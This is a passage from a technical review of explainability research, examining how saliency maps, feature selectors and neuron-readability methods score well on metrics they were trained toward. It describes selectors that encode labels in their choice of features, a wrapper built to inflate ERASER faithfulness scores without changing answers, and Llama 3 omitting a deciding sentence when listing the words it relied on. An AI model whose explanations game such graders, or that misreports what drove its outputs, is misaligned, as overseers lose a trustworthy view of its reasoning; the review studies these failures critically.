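To support their claim, Ismail and colleagues showed that the gradient maps looked cleaner, with most values near zero and a few standing out. On MNIST, they also replaced the most salient pixels with the black background and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A steeper fall gives a smaller area under the accuracy curve, which they counted as better.

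For text, they used two scores from the ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better.

Finally, they used synthetic time series in which they knew which values carried the signal. They reported precision and recall relative to a random ranking. Precision is the share of highlighted values that carry the signal, and recall is the share of signal-carrying values that the map highlights. The figures below are for plain gradient maps.

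| Evidence | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided training | Ranks features by gradient | Masks the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the maps | noisy | cleaner | yes | no |
| Area under accuracy curve, MNIST (lower is better) | 3360 | 1818 | yes | yes |
| Comprehensiveness, movie reviews | 0.200 | 0.240 | yes | yes |
| Comprehensiveness, FEVER (fact checking) | 0.007 | 0.008 | yes | yes |
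| Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.117 | 0.126 | yes | yes |
| Sufficiency, movie reviews (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.013 | yes | yes |
| Sufficiency, FEVER | 0.012 | 0.011 | yes | yes |
| Sufficiency, e-SNLI | 0.420 | 0.387 | yes | yes |
| Precision above random, convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | yes | only to set cut-offs |
| Precision above random, transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | yes | only to set cut-offs |
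| Recall above random, convolutional network | 0.125 | 0.171 | yes | only to set cut-offs |
| Recall above random, transformer | 0.102 | 0.104 | yes | only to set cut-offs |

All of this evidence depends on gradients, and only the synthetic tests compare the gradients with known answers from outside the network. The maps' appearance is the weakest evidence because the loss was designed to produce it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, also cites earlier work showing that some saliency methods can be insensitive to a network's parameters, so a map can look convincing without describing the network.

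Sufficiency is nearly the same as the training loss, since both compare the model's output on a full input with its output when the low-gradient features are removed. The improvement on movie reviews therefore mainly shows that the training carried over to new reviews. On the other two text datasets, randomly chosen words had better sufficiency (0.003 on FEVER and 0.366 on e-SNLI) than the highest-gradient words did with either kind of training.

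Among image datasets, Ismail and colleagues ran the removal test only on MNIST, because a black pixel there is known to be uninformative. In other pictures, replacing pixels produces images unlike any in the training data, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. The same objection applies to text, since a review with its key words missing is also unlike ordinary reviews, and both ERASER scores depend on such inputs.

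They also tried five ways of masking text and kept the one that gave the best results on the three text datasets. If they chose it using the same scores they reported, those scores also include a selection effect.

The synthetic tests are the best evidence, and their results are mixed. Ismail and colleagues tested four architectures with six saliency methods, for 48 comparisons of average precision or recall. Saliency-guided training improved the score in 34 of them. It did so in 23 of the 24 comparisons for the convolutional network and an LSTM (a network that processes a sequence step by step) with added attention to its inputs. For the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, it made the score worse in 9 of 12.

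Even here, the answer key records which values in the data contain the signal, not which ones the network uses. The signal was present in many values at once, so a network could classify a series using only a few of them, and an accurate map of that network would have low recall.

### What a steeper fall in accuracy can mean

The area under the MNIST curve fell by 46%, the largest improvement on any removal test in the study. This does not necessarily mean that the maps became more accurate, as a small example shows.

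Suppose four pixels always carry the same signal, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. One network averages all four pixels and another uses only one. They make the same prediction on every real image, and because both are linear, the gradient describes each exactly. Suppose we then set the pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest gradient. The averaging network stays at 100% accuracy until the last pixel is gone, then falls to 50%, so its average accuracy over the four steps is 87.5%. The one-pixel network falls to 50% at the first step and stays there, so its average is 50%.

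The one-pixel network gets a much better score, although both maps are perfectly accurate. Saliency-guided training favours this network, because randomising its three unused pixels leaves its output unchanged. Using fewer pixels may well make a network easier to explain, but it also makes the network more fragile, and neither means that its map is more faithful. The removal test is safer for comparing different maps of one network, because the network's sensitivity is then the same for every map.

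### Training directly on insertion and deletion

In *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024) trained networks to score well on two common measures of faithfulness, then reported the networks' scores on the same measures.

Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the original pixels in order of importance according to the map. Deletion starts from the full image and blanks out pixels in the same order. If S is the number of steps, the scores are

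insertion = (1/S) Σₛ f(only the top s pixels),
deletion = (1/S) Σₛ f(all but the top s pixels),

where f is the predicted probability of the class in question. A good map should have high insertion and low deletion, since a few important pixels should be enough to make the prediction and removing them should destroy it.

Neither score can serve directly as a training loss, because a pixel is either in the top s or not, and a tiny change in its importance usually leaves the score unchanged. Yoshikawa and Iwata replaced this sharp cut-off with a smooth one by blending each pixel with the background according to how far its importance is above or below the cut-off. They then fine-tuned the network to predict well, raise the insertion score and lower the deletion score.

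They also used insertion and deletion, along with accuracy, to choose the training settings and decide when to stop. They made these choices on validation images and reported results on separate test images, but used the same metric and the same explainer for both. The explainer was either Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from a network's inner activations and their gradients, or LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

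With Grad-CAM, both scores improved for 57.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Testing on new images doesn't remove the effect of training, so this result shows only that the optimisation generalised to them.

Yoshikawa and Iwata tested for overfitting to the two scores using a third measure, sensitivity-n, which they had not optimised. It measures how well the drop in confidence from masking random parts of the image matches the total importance assigned to those parts. This score improved too, so the gain was not specific to the two formulas. But sensitivity-n uses the same explainers and also depends on how the network responds to masked images, which the network had seen throughout training.

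They argued that this experience put their network at a disadvantage, because other networks may react strongly to any masking and so get inflated scores. That is plausible for deletion, where a sharp drop is good. The bias should run the other way for insertion, since a network used to mostly blank images can probably recognise an object from fewer pixels. Their comparison with a network trained to resist adversarial attacks fits this pattern, since their own network was significantly better on insertion but only comparable or better on deletion.

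### Training for fidelity and testing it on people

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, also trained on a measure of explanation quality, but they added a test with people. Their measure was fidelity, which is how closely a simple explanation g matches the network f near an input x:

fidelity error = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over points x′ near x.

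Here g is a linear function that estimates how much the output would change if each feature changed. During training, their method samples points around each example, fits a linear function to the network's outputs there, and adds the squared error of that fit to the loss. This pushes the network to be nearly linear in the small region around each example.

They measured the result on test data with LIME and with MAPLE, an explainer that uses decision trees to determine which points count as near. On a housing dataset, the fidelity error fell from 0.140 to 0.057 with LIME and from 0.066 to 0.033 with MAPLE, while the error in predicting house prices stayed about the same.

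The claim about fidelity is sound, even though training and scoring use the same metric. The score compares the linear explanation with the network's outputs at new points, so a lower error means that the explanation describes the network better there. A lower error doesn't show that the explanation is more useful to a person, which is what Plumb and colleagues wanted to know.

Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people online and kept 54 after removing those with extremely long rounds. Each participant had to raise a network's predicted house price by a set amount, changing one feature at a time, with an explanation to guide each step. Participants worked on an ordinary network and a fidelity-trained one side by side, starting from the same house. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses.

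Participants needed 8.00 steps on average with the fidelity-trained network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Twenty-eight participants found the explanations for the fidelity-trained network more useful, 11 chose the others, and 15 had no preference. Plumb and colleagues concluded that fidelity and stability (how little an explanation changes between nearby inputs) remain good proxies for interpretability even when a model is optimised for them directly.

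The study is an outside check because the number of steps does not come from the fidelity formula, and the result could have gone the other way. Some participants preferred the ordinary network because its price sometimes jumped unexpectedly into the target range. But the task is close to what fidelity measures, since both concern the effect of small changes to the input. Participants also saw explanations for both networks at every step, so the study can't rule out that the fidelity-trained network was easier to steer and would have taken fewer steps even without explanations.

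### Explainers that match their metric by construction

The same circularity can arise when the network stays fixed and researchers compare explainers. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show this for sensitivity metrics, which change the inputs slightly and check whether the explanation predicts the network's response. Many of these metrics measure the total error

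Σₙ F(m(n), m(x) + I · (n − x)),

where m is the model, n is an artificial point near the input x, I is the list of feature importances, and F measures the gap between the real output and the predicted one.

The explainer with the best possible score is the one whose I minimises this sum. If the error is squared and the points are drawn at random from a normal distribution, that explainer is LIME. As the points move closer to x, it becomes the plain gradient. Another choice of points gives SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. The metric designer's choice of points and error function therefore determines which explainer scores best before any are compared.

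LIME keeps the model fixed and adjusts the importances to reduce the error. Plumb and colleagues' fidelity training fits the importances in the same way, then adjusts the model to reduce the remaining error.

In one sense the argument of Rawal and colleagues is too broad, because for any score a computer can calculate, one can define an explainer that maximises it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this for insertion in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They define the best ranking of pixels as the one with the largest area under the insertion curve, then train a separate network to approximate it while the original model stays frozen. As expected, their explainer beats others on faithfulness measured by these curves. They also report good results on other tests, which are more informative. The argument of Rawal and colleagues is still important because people already use the explainers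 that have a built-in advantage.

They also tested whether this matters in practice, using models that based decisions on a protected attribute such as sex or race. An adversary had altered these models so that LIME or SHAP would attribute the decisions to a harmless feature. A good metric should score an explanation higher if it identifies the protected attribute. Of two common sensitivity metrics, PGI failed in 3 of 10 cases and PGU in 7 of 10.

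Their own metric, AXE, succeeded in all ten. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds real data points with similar values on those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for those points match its prediction for the original point. Because AXE uses only real data, the adversary could not mislead it with the model's behaviour on artificial points. Someone could still build an explainer to maximise AXE, and AXE would then need an outside check too.

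### Testing the metrics themselves

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer proposed a test of explanations that they could also use on the metrics. They turn an explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gives for each feature, then measure how well the predictor reproduces the model's outputs on held-out data. They fit only the overall level, so a clever fitting procedure can't make up for a poor explanation.

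Selbæk and Hammer first checked that worthless explanations score poorly. A score of 1 means perfect reproduction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Predictors built from SHAP scored 0.798, but the score fell to −0.416 when they shuffled the effects among the values of each feature.

They also identified a tempting version of the test that would have been uninformative. The SHAP values for an input always add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction. A predictor that interpolates between these totals therefore reproduces the model's outputs just as well with made-up individual values, as long as the totals stay the same.

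To test six metrics, researchers damaged explanations by known amounts and counted how often each metric gave the intact version the better score. Random guessing would pick the intact version half the time.

| Metric | Correct on average | Correct against shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's predictor test | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
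| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

The infidelity metric usually scored shuffled explanations better than intact ones, because it responds largely to the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated an explanation is on a few features, which added noise tends to increase. This weakens one part of the case for saliency-guided training, since Ismail and colleagues counted sparser maps as an improvement.

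Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the comparison may favour their own test, because they damaged the same curves they use to build their predictors. They also used tabular data and ordinary models, so their results do not show how the metrics behave after a network has trained on them.

### Whether the networks are really easier to explain

Training can make a network's gradients cleaner by making the network simpler, in which case the maps and their scores improve for a good reason. Ismail and colleagues' saliency-guided training supports this defence because it replaces the low-gradient inputs and penalises any change in the output. A network that satisfies this penalty depends little on those inputs. A plain penalty on gradients could hide an input that still matters, because even an important input can have a tiny gradient when the network is very confident.

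Changing the network also avoids a problem with smoothing the map afterwards. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that an explanation smoothed after training in effect explains a smoother substitute for the network, and is somewhat less faithful to the original. With saliency-guided training, the map describes the network that people will use. However, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made maps sparser but could make them less stable in some respects.

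An experiment with a planted shortcut could distinguish better explanations from inflated scores. Researchers could add a small mark to every training picture of one class, then train one network normally and another with saliency guidance. Adding the mark to other pictures would show how much each network relied on it, without using gradients. If both relied on it equally and the saliency-guided network's maps revealed it more often, the explanations would have improved. If those maps cleanly outlined the object but the mark still changed the predictions, the better scores would be misleading.

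Another way to tell them apart is to compare people who see the explanations with people who don't, as Barez and colleagues describe. Suppose people correctly predict an ordinary network's answers 60% of the time without maps and 65% with them, and a saliency-guided network's answers 70% of the time without maps and 75% with them. The saliency-guided network is easier to predict, but its maps are no more helpful, because maps add five points in both cases. If people instead reached 85% with the saliency-guided network's maps, the maps would add fifteen points and the defence would be right.

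Another useful control would be a network trained with the same amount of masking, but of randomly chosen features. If its scores rose as much, the gain would come from experience with masked inputs rather than from the saliency maps.

No one appears to have independently re-tested saliency-guided training since 2024. The closest study is *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a baseline for a competing method. On MNIST, saliency-guided training reduced the area under the accuracy curve by 17%, from 5353 to 4459, compared with 46% in the original study. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 92.8%, a larger loss than Ismail and colleagues had reported. The differences may partly reflect different settings, since Karkehabadi and colleagues masked a quarter of the features instead of half. They also had a reason to want a weak baseline,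 and they graded it with the same kind of removal test, so even the smaller gain has no outside confirmation.

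## Explainers that select features for a predictor trained alongside them

Some researchers explain predictions by training two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and keeps a few features, and a predictor receives only those features and predicts the label. Researchers treat the predictor's accuracy as evidence that the selected features explain the label, since the predictor receives no others. But the predictor also receives information about which features were selected, and training can turn that choice into a code for the label. The validation is circular because the selector was trained to improve the same accuracy that researchers offer as evidence.

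### How the two networks are trained

For an input x with D features, the selector outputs a mask s, a list of D ones and zeros with a one for each feature it keeps. The function m(x, s) leaves those features as they are and replaces the others with a fixed value, usually zero. Training adjusts the selector's weights β and the predictor's weights θ together to maximise

E[ log q_θ(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ], with s drawn from q_β(s | x).

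The first term is higher when the predictor gives the true label y a high probability. The second penalizes each feature kept, with λ setting the size of the penalty. INVASE, a well-known method of this kind, lets the number of features vary from one input to the next, while L2X (2018) fixes the number in advance.

Training the selector and predictor together is useful because a predictor that has seen only complete inputs may give arbitrary outputs when most features are blank. Training it on inputs masked by the selector solves that problem, but also lets the predictor learn what each mask means.

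### How a selector can signal the label

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example in which half the patients have pneumonia, half have a cold, and a lab test distinguishes the two perfectly. The selector takes the lab test result and the patient's height and hair colour as input, and may keep only one of the three.

| Diagnosis | Feature the selector keeps | Predictor's answer |
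|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Height | Pneumonia |
| Cold | Hair colour | Cold |

The predictor is right every time, although neither height nor hair colour is related to the diagnosis, because it ignores the feature's value and responds only to which feature it receives. A selector that always keeps the lab test also gets 100%, so accuracy can't be used to distinguish the two selectors.

The penalty on the number of selected features makes this problem worse. Suppose the selector keeps height for pneumonia and nothing for a cold, which averages half a feature per patient. Perfect predictions contribute log 1 = 0 to the objective, so with λ = 0.1 this selector scores −0.05, while one that always keeps the lab test scores −0.1. Training therefore favours the selector that encodes the diagnosis in its choice of features.

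Neil Jethani and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Have We Learned to Explain*. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best-scoring selector never keeps more than one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a selector that keeps one pixel or none has 785 possible selections, more than enough to encode which of the ten digits is shown. Keeping two pixels allows more than 300,000 selections, enough to encode degrees of certainty as well.

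A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant image and pass only that image to the predictor. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so accuracy doesn't drop. Troponin then never appears in an explanation, even though it mattered for every patient.

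### A grader trained on random selections

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a third network, EVAL-X, as a separate grader. During training, they independently masked each feature with 50% probability, whatever the input was. These masks carry no information about the label, so the network can learn only from the values it sees. With enough data and capacity, it would learn the true probability of each label given any subset of features. A selector's grade is EVAL-X's accuracy on the features the selector kept. In the pneumonia example, EVAL-X would be right half the time.

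Retraining a network on the selector's masked inputs, as the earlier method ROAR does, would not work because the new network could learn the code just as the original predictor did.

Jethani and colleagues graded L2X, INVASE, their own method REAL-X, and a control called BASE-X. The control uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the explainer and predictor jointly, so any difference between it and REAL-X comes from joint training. On MNIST, they set each method to keep as few pixels as possible while staying within 5% of the 97.8% accuracy of a network given every pixel.

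| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the digit from a single pixel 96% of the time, while EVAL-X, given the same pixel, was right 11.4% of the time, little better than guessing. The 11.4% may slightly understate how informative the pixel is. EVAL-X was trained on images in which coin flips kept about 392 of the 784 pixels, so it was in effect never trained on an input with only one. Even so, the brightness of one pixel can't identify ten digits with 96% accuracy.

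They could check EVAL-X more closely on synthetic data with 11 features, because there were only 2,048 subsets and they could train a separate network for each. EVAL-X's scores were slightly lower than those of the separate networks but gave almost the same ranking of methods.

In these synthetic datasets, the eleventh feature determined which of two formulas produced the label, as troponin does in the medical example. REAL-X always selected it. L2X selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, depending on the dataset, and INVASE between 38% and 47%. Omitting it barely affected EVAL-X's accuracy, which on the first dataset was 68.6% for REAL-X's selections and 68.4% for L2X's, even though L2X had left out the eleventh feature in three cases out of four. EVAL-X is therefore much better at detecting a crude code like the single pixel than a missing feature of this kind.

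### REAL-X and the radiologists

REAL-X removes joint training. Its predictor learns from random masks, as EVAL-X does, and the selector then learns to keep the few features on which that predictor does best. Because the predictor never learns from the selector's masks, it can't learn to infer the label from which features the selector chose.

The 86.7% score that EVAL-X gave REAL-X is still an example of circular validation. The predictor that shaped REAL-X's selections was trained with the same objective and data as EVAL-X, so the two probably share errors. The results on synthetic data are better evidence for REAL-X because the correct features were known in advance.

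The radiologists' rankings are also independent of EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues trained all four methods on chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate on the same regions, and no more accurate on those selected by INVASE or BASE-X. For each of 50 test X-rays, two radiologists then saw the four methods' selections in random order, judged which showed enough to make the diagnosis, and ranked them, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

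Only two raters judged the selections, and they assessed whether a selection made medical sense, not whether a network had used it. That standard is fair for learning which parts of an X-ray reveal the disease, but wrong for explaining a particular network.

### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, defined the problem precisely. Let S be the set of features the selector keeps and x_S their values. A selector has no label leakage if

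p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector kept S).

In words, once we know the values of the features shown, learning that the selector chose them gives us no more information about the label. Feature leakage is defined the same way, with the values of the hidden features in place of y. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when its probability of keeping S depends only on the values in S, and not on any hidden feature.

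Under this condition, the choice of the first feature can't depend on the input, because the selector has not yet revealed any values. The paper's method, SUWR, therefore chooses its first feature without looking at the input. It then picks each further feature using only the values already revealed, never drops a selected feature, and stops when it has enough. If every combination of feature values can occur, a leak-free selector limited to one feature can't adapt its choice to the input.

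A selector can leak even when its predictor has learned no code. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are fair coins worth 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. When both coins are hidden, a predictor trained on random masks predicts the average, 1, which is the best possible prediction without either value. The selector can hide both coins whenever the sum is 1, so that this prediction is correct, and show both when the sum is 0 or 2. Every prediction is then correct, with an average of one coin shown. To match that accuracy, a leak-free selector would have to show both coins every time.

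REAL-X has this weakness. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten binary features, small enough that they could closely approximate the lowest error a leak-free selector could reach with any given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had lower error than that limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features. The error limit, unlike the ceiling in the brain-imaging dispute, follows from the complete list of possible inputs.

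Leakage doesn't necessarily improve predictions on new data. Oosterhuis and colleagues compared SUWR with the four other methods on synthetic problems like those of 2021, using separate test sets. SUWR predicted better than all four on the three problems with a deciding feature. The researchers think leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit.

### Inflating the ERASER and EVAL-X scores

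Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tested what happens when someone deliberately tries to raise an explanation score. They used comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two ERASER scores that Ismail and colleagues had used, and reversed the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both. The two scores then add up to f(e) − f(x without e), where f is the model's confidence in the label it predicts for the full text x, and e is the highlighted words. The total can't exceed 1. Both terms depend on how the model behaves on fragments that nobody would normally submit, so a developer can change them without changing any answer that users see.

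Hsia and colleagues did this by putting a wrapper around an existing model:

1. A detector, trained for the purpose, classifies each incoming text as a complete text, the highlighted words for a particular label, or the words left over after removing them.
2. If the text is complete, the original model answers as usual.
3. If it consists of highlighted words for a label, the wrapper reports 100% confidence in that label.
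4. If it consists of leftover words, the wrapper reports zero confidence in that label.

The experiments used film reviews and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The table gives the sum of the two scores for different ways of choosing the highlighted words.

| Highlighted words chosen by | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
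| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Chance | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The model's performance on complete texts did not change, and neither did the explanations, apart from rare mistakes by the detector. Yet randomly highlighted words now scored 0.77 on the reviews, twice as much as the best unwrapped method. (The figures for random words are identical in the two datasets, which may be a copying error, but they also rose from −0.29 to 0.47 on a third dataset.)

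Ordinary training can push a network toward the same behavior as this deliberately built wrapper. Yoshikawa and Iwata trained networks to be confident when only the important pixels remain and unconfident when those pixels are gone, just as the wrapper is. We can't tell from a high score whether a network has come to depend on those pixels or has only learned how to respond to masked images.

The wrapper has no effect on EVAL-X, which does not use the original model. Hsia and colleagues raised its score in two other ways. In the first, an ordinary model predicts the label, and a simple program then highlights the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten highlighted words and 92.4% accurate with a hundred, compared with 92.5% for the model. They had treated a drop of more than 10% as the sign of a code, so these explanations passed.

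The second way targets the grader, EVAL-X, directly. Anyone with access to EVAL-X can search a review for a single word that makes it output the desired label. Hsia and colleagues, working without access, trained four copies of EVAL-X from the published recipe and selected words by majority vote among the copies. With a hundred words, the real EVAL-X was 91.0% accurate.

As with the two coins, the first method's choice of words can give away the answer even if each word is sound evidence. Words typical of negative reviews often are evidence that a review is negative, and EVAL-X correctly scores them as predictive of the label. But the program would highlight the same words however the model had reached its prediction, and it leaves out words that point the other way. If a review praises the acting and attacks the plot, the program can highlight only the praise or only the complaints, depending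 on the model's verdict.

EVAL-X's independence depends on how the selector was trained. L2X predates EVAL-X and was trained without random masks, so the drop from 96.0% to 11.4% is strong evidence of a code. When someone trains a selector against EVAL-X or a copy of it, the score partly measures how well the selector has learned EVAL-X's responses. Keeping EVAL-X's weights secret does not restore its independence, because networks trained by the same recipe on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Optimising for EVAL-X can still be useful. REAL-X found the deciding feature every time, but we know this from the synthetic data, not from its EVAL-X score.

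### Repairs to the graders

*F-Fidelity* (2024) addresses scores that depend on removing parts of the input. Random explanations sometimes scored higher on an older measure of this type than explanations that matched the known answer. *F-Fidelity* fine-tunes the network on inputs with random parts missing, then never removes more during grading than during fine-tuning. This limit would also have prevented the doubt about EVAL-X and the single pixel. However, the fine-tuned network is no longer the one people wanted to explain, and Hsia and colleagues had already made this objection to ROAR.

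Puli and colleagues say an explanation encodes if knowing which features were selected adds information about the label beyond those features' values, which is essentially label leakage. They score explanations by the average log probability that EVAL-X gives the true label, so higher scores are better. They proved that an explanation with the best possible score does not encode, but among explanations below that optimum, one that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't.

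Their example uses three coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. An explanation may show only one coin. Someone who sees only a, without knowing why it was shown, should expect the label to match it 70% of the time. A selector that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 raises the actual rate to 90% and scores −0.44, while always showing a scores −0.61. The encoding explanation scores higher even though it hides c. The guarantee therefore helps little when explanations have to be short, as they usually do. It also does not cover grading by accuracy, the measure that Hsia and colleagues inflated.

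Puli and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter grader:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the choice of features, given their values).

If α is large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. A test of this used pictures made of four patches, in which the colour of one patch decided which of two animal photographs set the label. Showing only the deciding photograph, which is an encoding explanation, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same photograph. On STRIPE-X, the encoding explanation fell to −0.87, while always showing the same photograph still scored −0.61. When REAL-X was limited to one patch, it selected the deciding photograph on every picture.

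They also found encoding in explanations written by Llama 3, a language model that was not trained alongside a predictor. They gave it short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. They prompted the model to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

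The guarantee for STRIPE-X assumes exact probabilities, but in practice trained networks estimate them. Puli and colleagues suggest training explainers to maximise STRIPE-X. That would make STRIPE-X a shaping method, and explainers could then exploit its estimation errors as they can exploit EVAL-X's.

Other researchers have changed the training instead. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a selector that kept a full stop from positive beer reviews but not negative ones, so the predictor learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. To find such associations, they trained an attacker to pick words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong label, then trained the predictor to favour neither label when given those words. The attacker's success rate fell from a very high level to about 50%. This is weak evidence, because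 they had trained the predictor against that attacker.

Their comparison with words that people had marked as relevant is more convincing. On hotel reviews about service, the ordinary method was 97.5% accurate, but only 34% of the words it selected were marked. With the attacker, that share rose to 47% and accuracy fell to 97.0%, so someone who judged the explanations by the predictor's accuracy would have preferred the ordinary method's worse ones.

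*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) kept joint training but replaced hidden features with random values drawn from the data instead of a fixed blank value, which makes it hard for the predictor to tell which features are hidden. In synthetic tests like those of 2021, the method typically kept the deciding feature in every case, as REAL-X did, while INVASE kept it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. Their theory predicts a rate near 50% when the selector uses a code, because the selector can hide the feature for one half of its range and the predictor can infer from the blank that the value is in that half.

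Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, although both 2024 papers found that it leaks. Ellinson and colleagues tested whether a method keeps the deciding feature when there is no limit on how many features it can select, and REAL-X passes that test. Puli and colleagues let it select only one feature, and Oosterhuis and colleagues counted any influence of hidden features on the selection as leakage. The selector in Hide&Seek also processes the whole input before choosing features, so it is not guaranteed to meet the stricter condition set by Oosterhuis and colleagues. Ellinson and colleagues did not include SUWR in their comparison.

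## Networks built to be readable and then graded on readability

Developers can also make a network easier to read by constraining its neurons or connections throughout training. Anthropic did this with transformers in 2022, as did OpenAI in 2025, and each company graded its networks on a measure close to the constraint it had imposed.

Both wanted to reduce polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat heads and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction across several neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each feature then interferes with the other two, but this does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

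### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output. They wanted one that would penalise a network for spreading a feature over many neurons. If x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer, the new function is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

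The softmax values add up to 1, so large inputs suppress small ones. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. One feature gives a single neuron an input of 4, while another gives four neurons an input of 2 each, and all other inputs are zero. Both input vectors have length 4, so the two features are equally strong by that measure. After SoLU, the single neuron outputs 3.5, but each of the four neurons outputs only 0.44. A network should therefore perform better if important features have their own neurons.

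With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, as one would expect if superposition had been useful to them. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting models performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, up to 50 billion parameters.

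### The blinded rating

Three of the researchers then rated 60 neurons from each model, using SoLU models and ordinary models of five sizes. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern in about 20 pieces of text on which it fired strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The raters saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one came from.

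In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't identify in two minutes. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two models of that size, so some of the gain may not come from SoLU.

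### Features in the weak activations

The raters saw each neuron's activations before the extra LayerNorm, but the rest of the network receives them after it. In the example with eight neurons, the single neuron's output is eight times as large as each of the four others' before LayerNorm (3.5 against 0.44), but less than three times as large afterwards (2.6 against 1.0). A feature that looks negligible to a rater can therefore have a large effect on the network.

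The formula shows this too. The softmax divides every activation in the layer by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any such common factor. The network would therefore compute exactly the same thing with x × exp(x), which has no division, so the division changes only the numbers that the raters looked at.

Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that LayerNorm let the network "smuggle" spread-out features through as small activations, making those features even harder to study than in an ordinary model. To check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but the result matches what the formula predicts.

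Blinding the raters stopped them from favouring SoLU because they hoped it would work, but it could not reveal the problem. They judged every neuron by its strongest firings before LayerNorm, and SoLU was designed to make strong firings cleaner, so even a perfectly neutral rater would have given it the same advantage. Similarly, a brain researcher who didn't know the hypothesis would still compute an inflated correlation from voxels that someone else had selected for showing that correlation.

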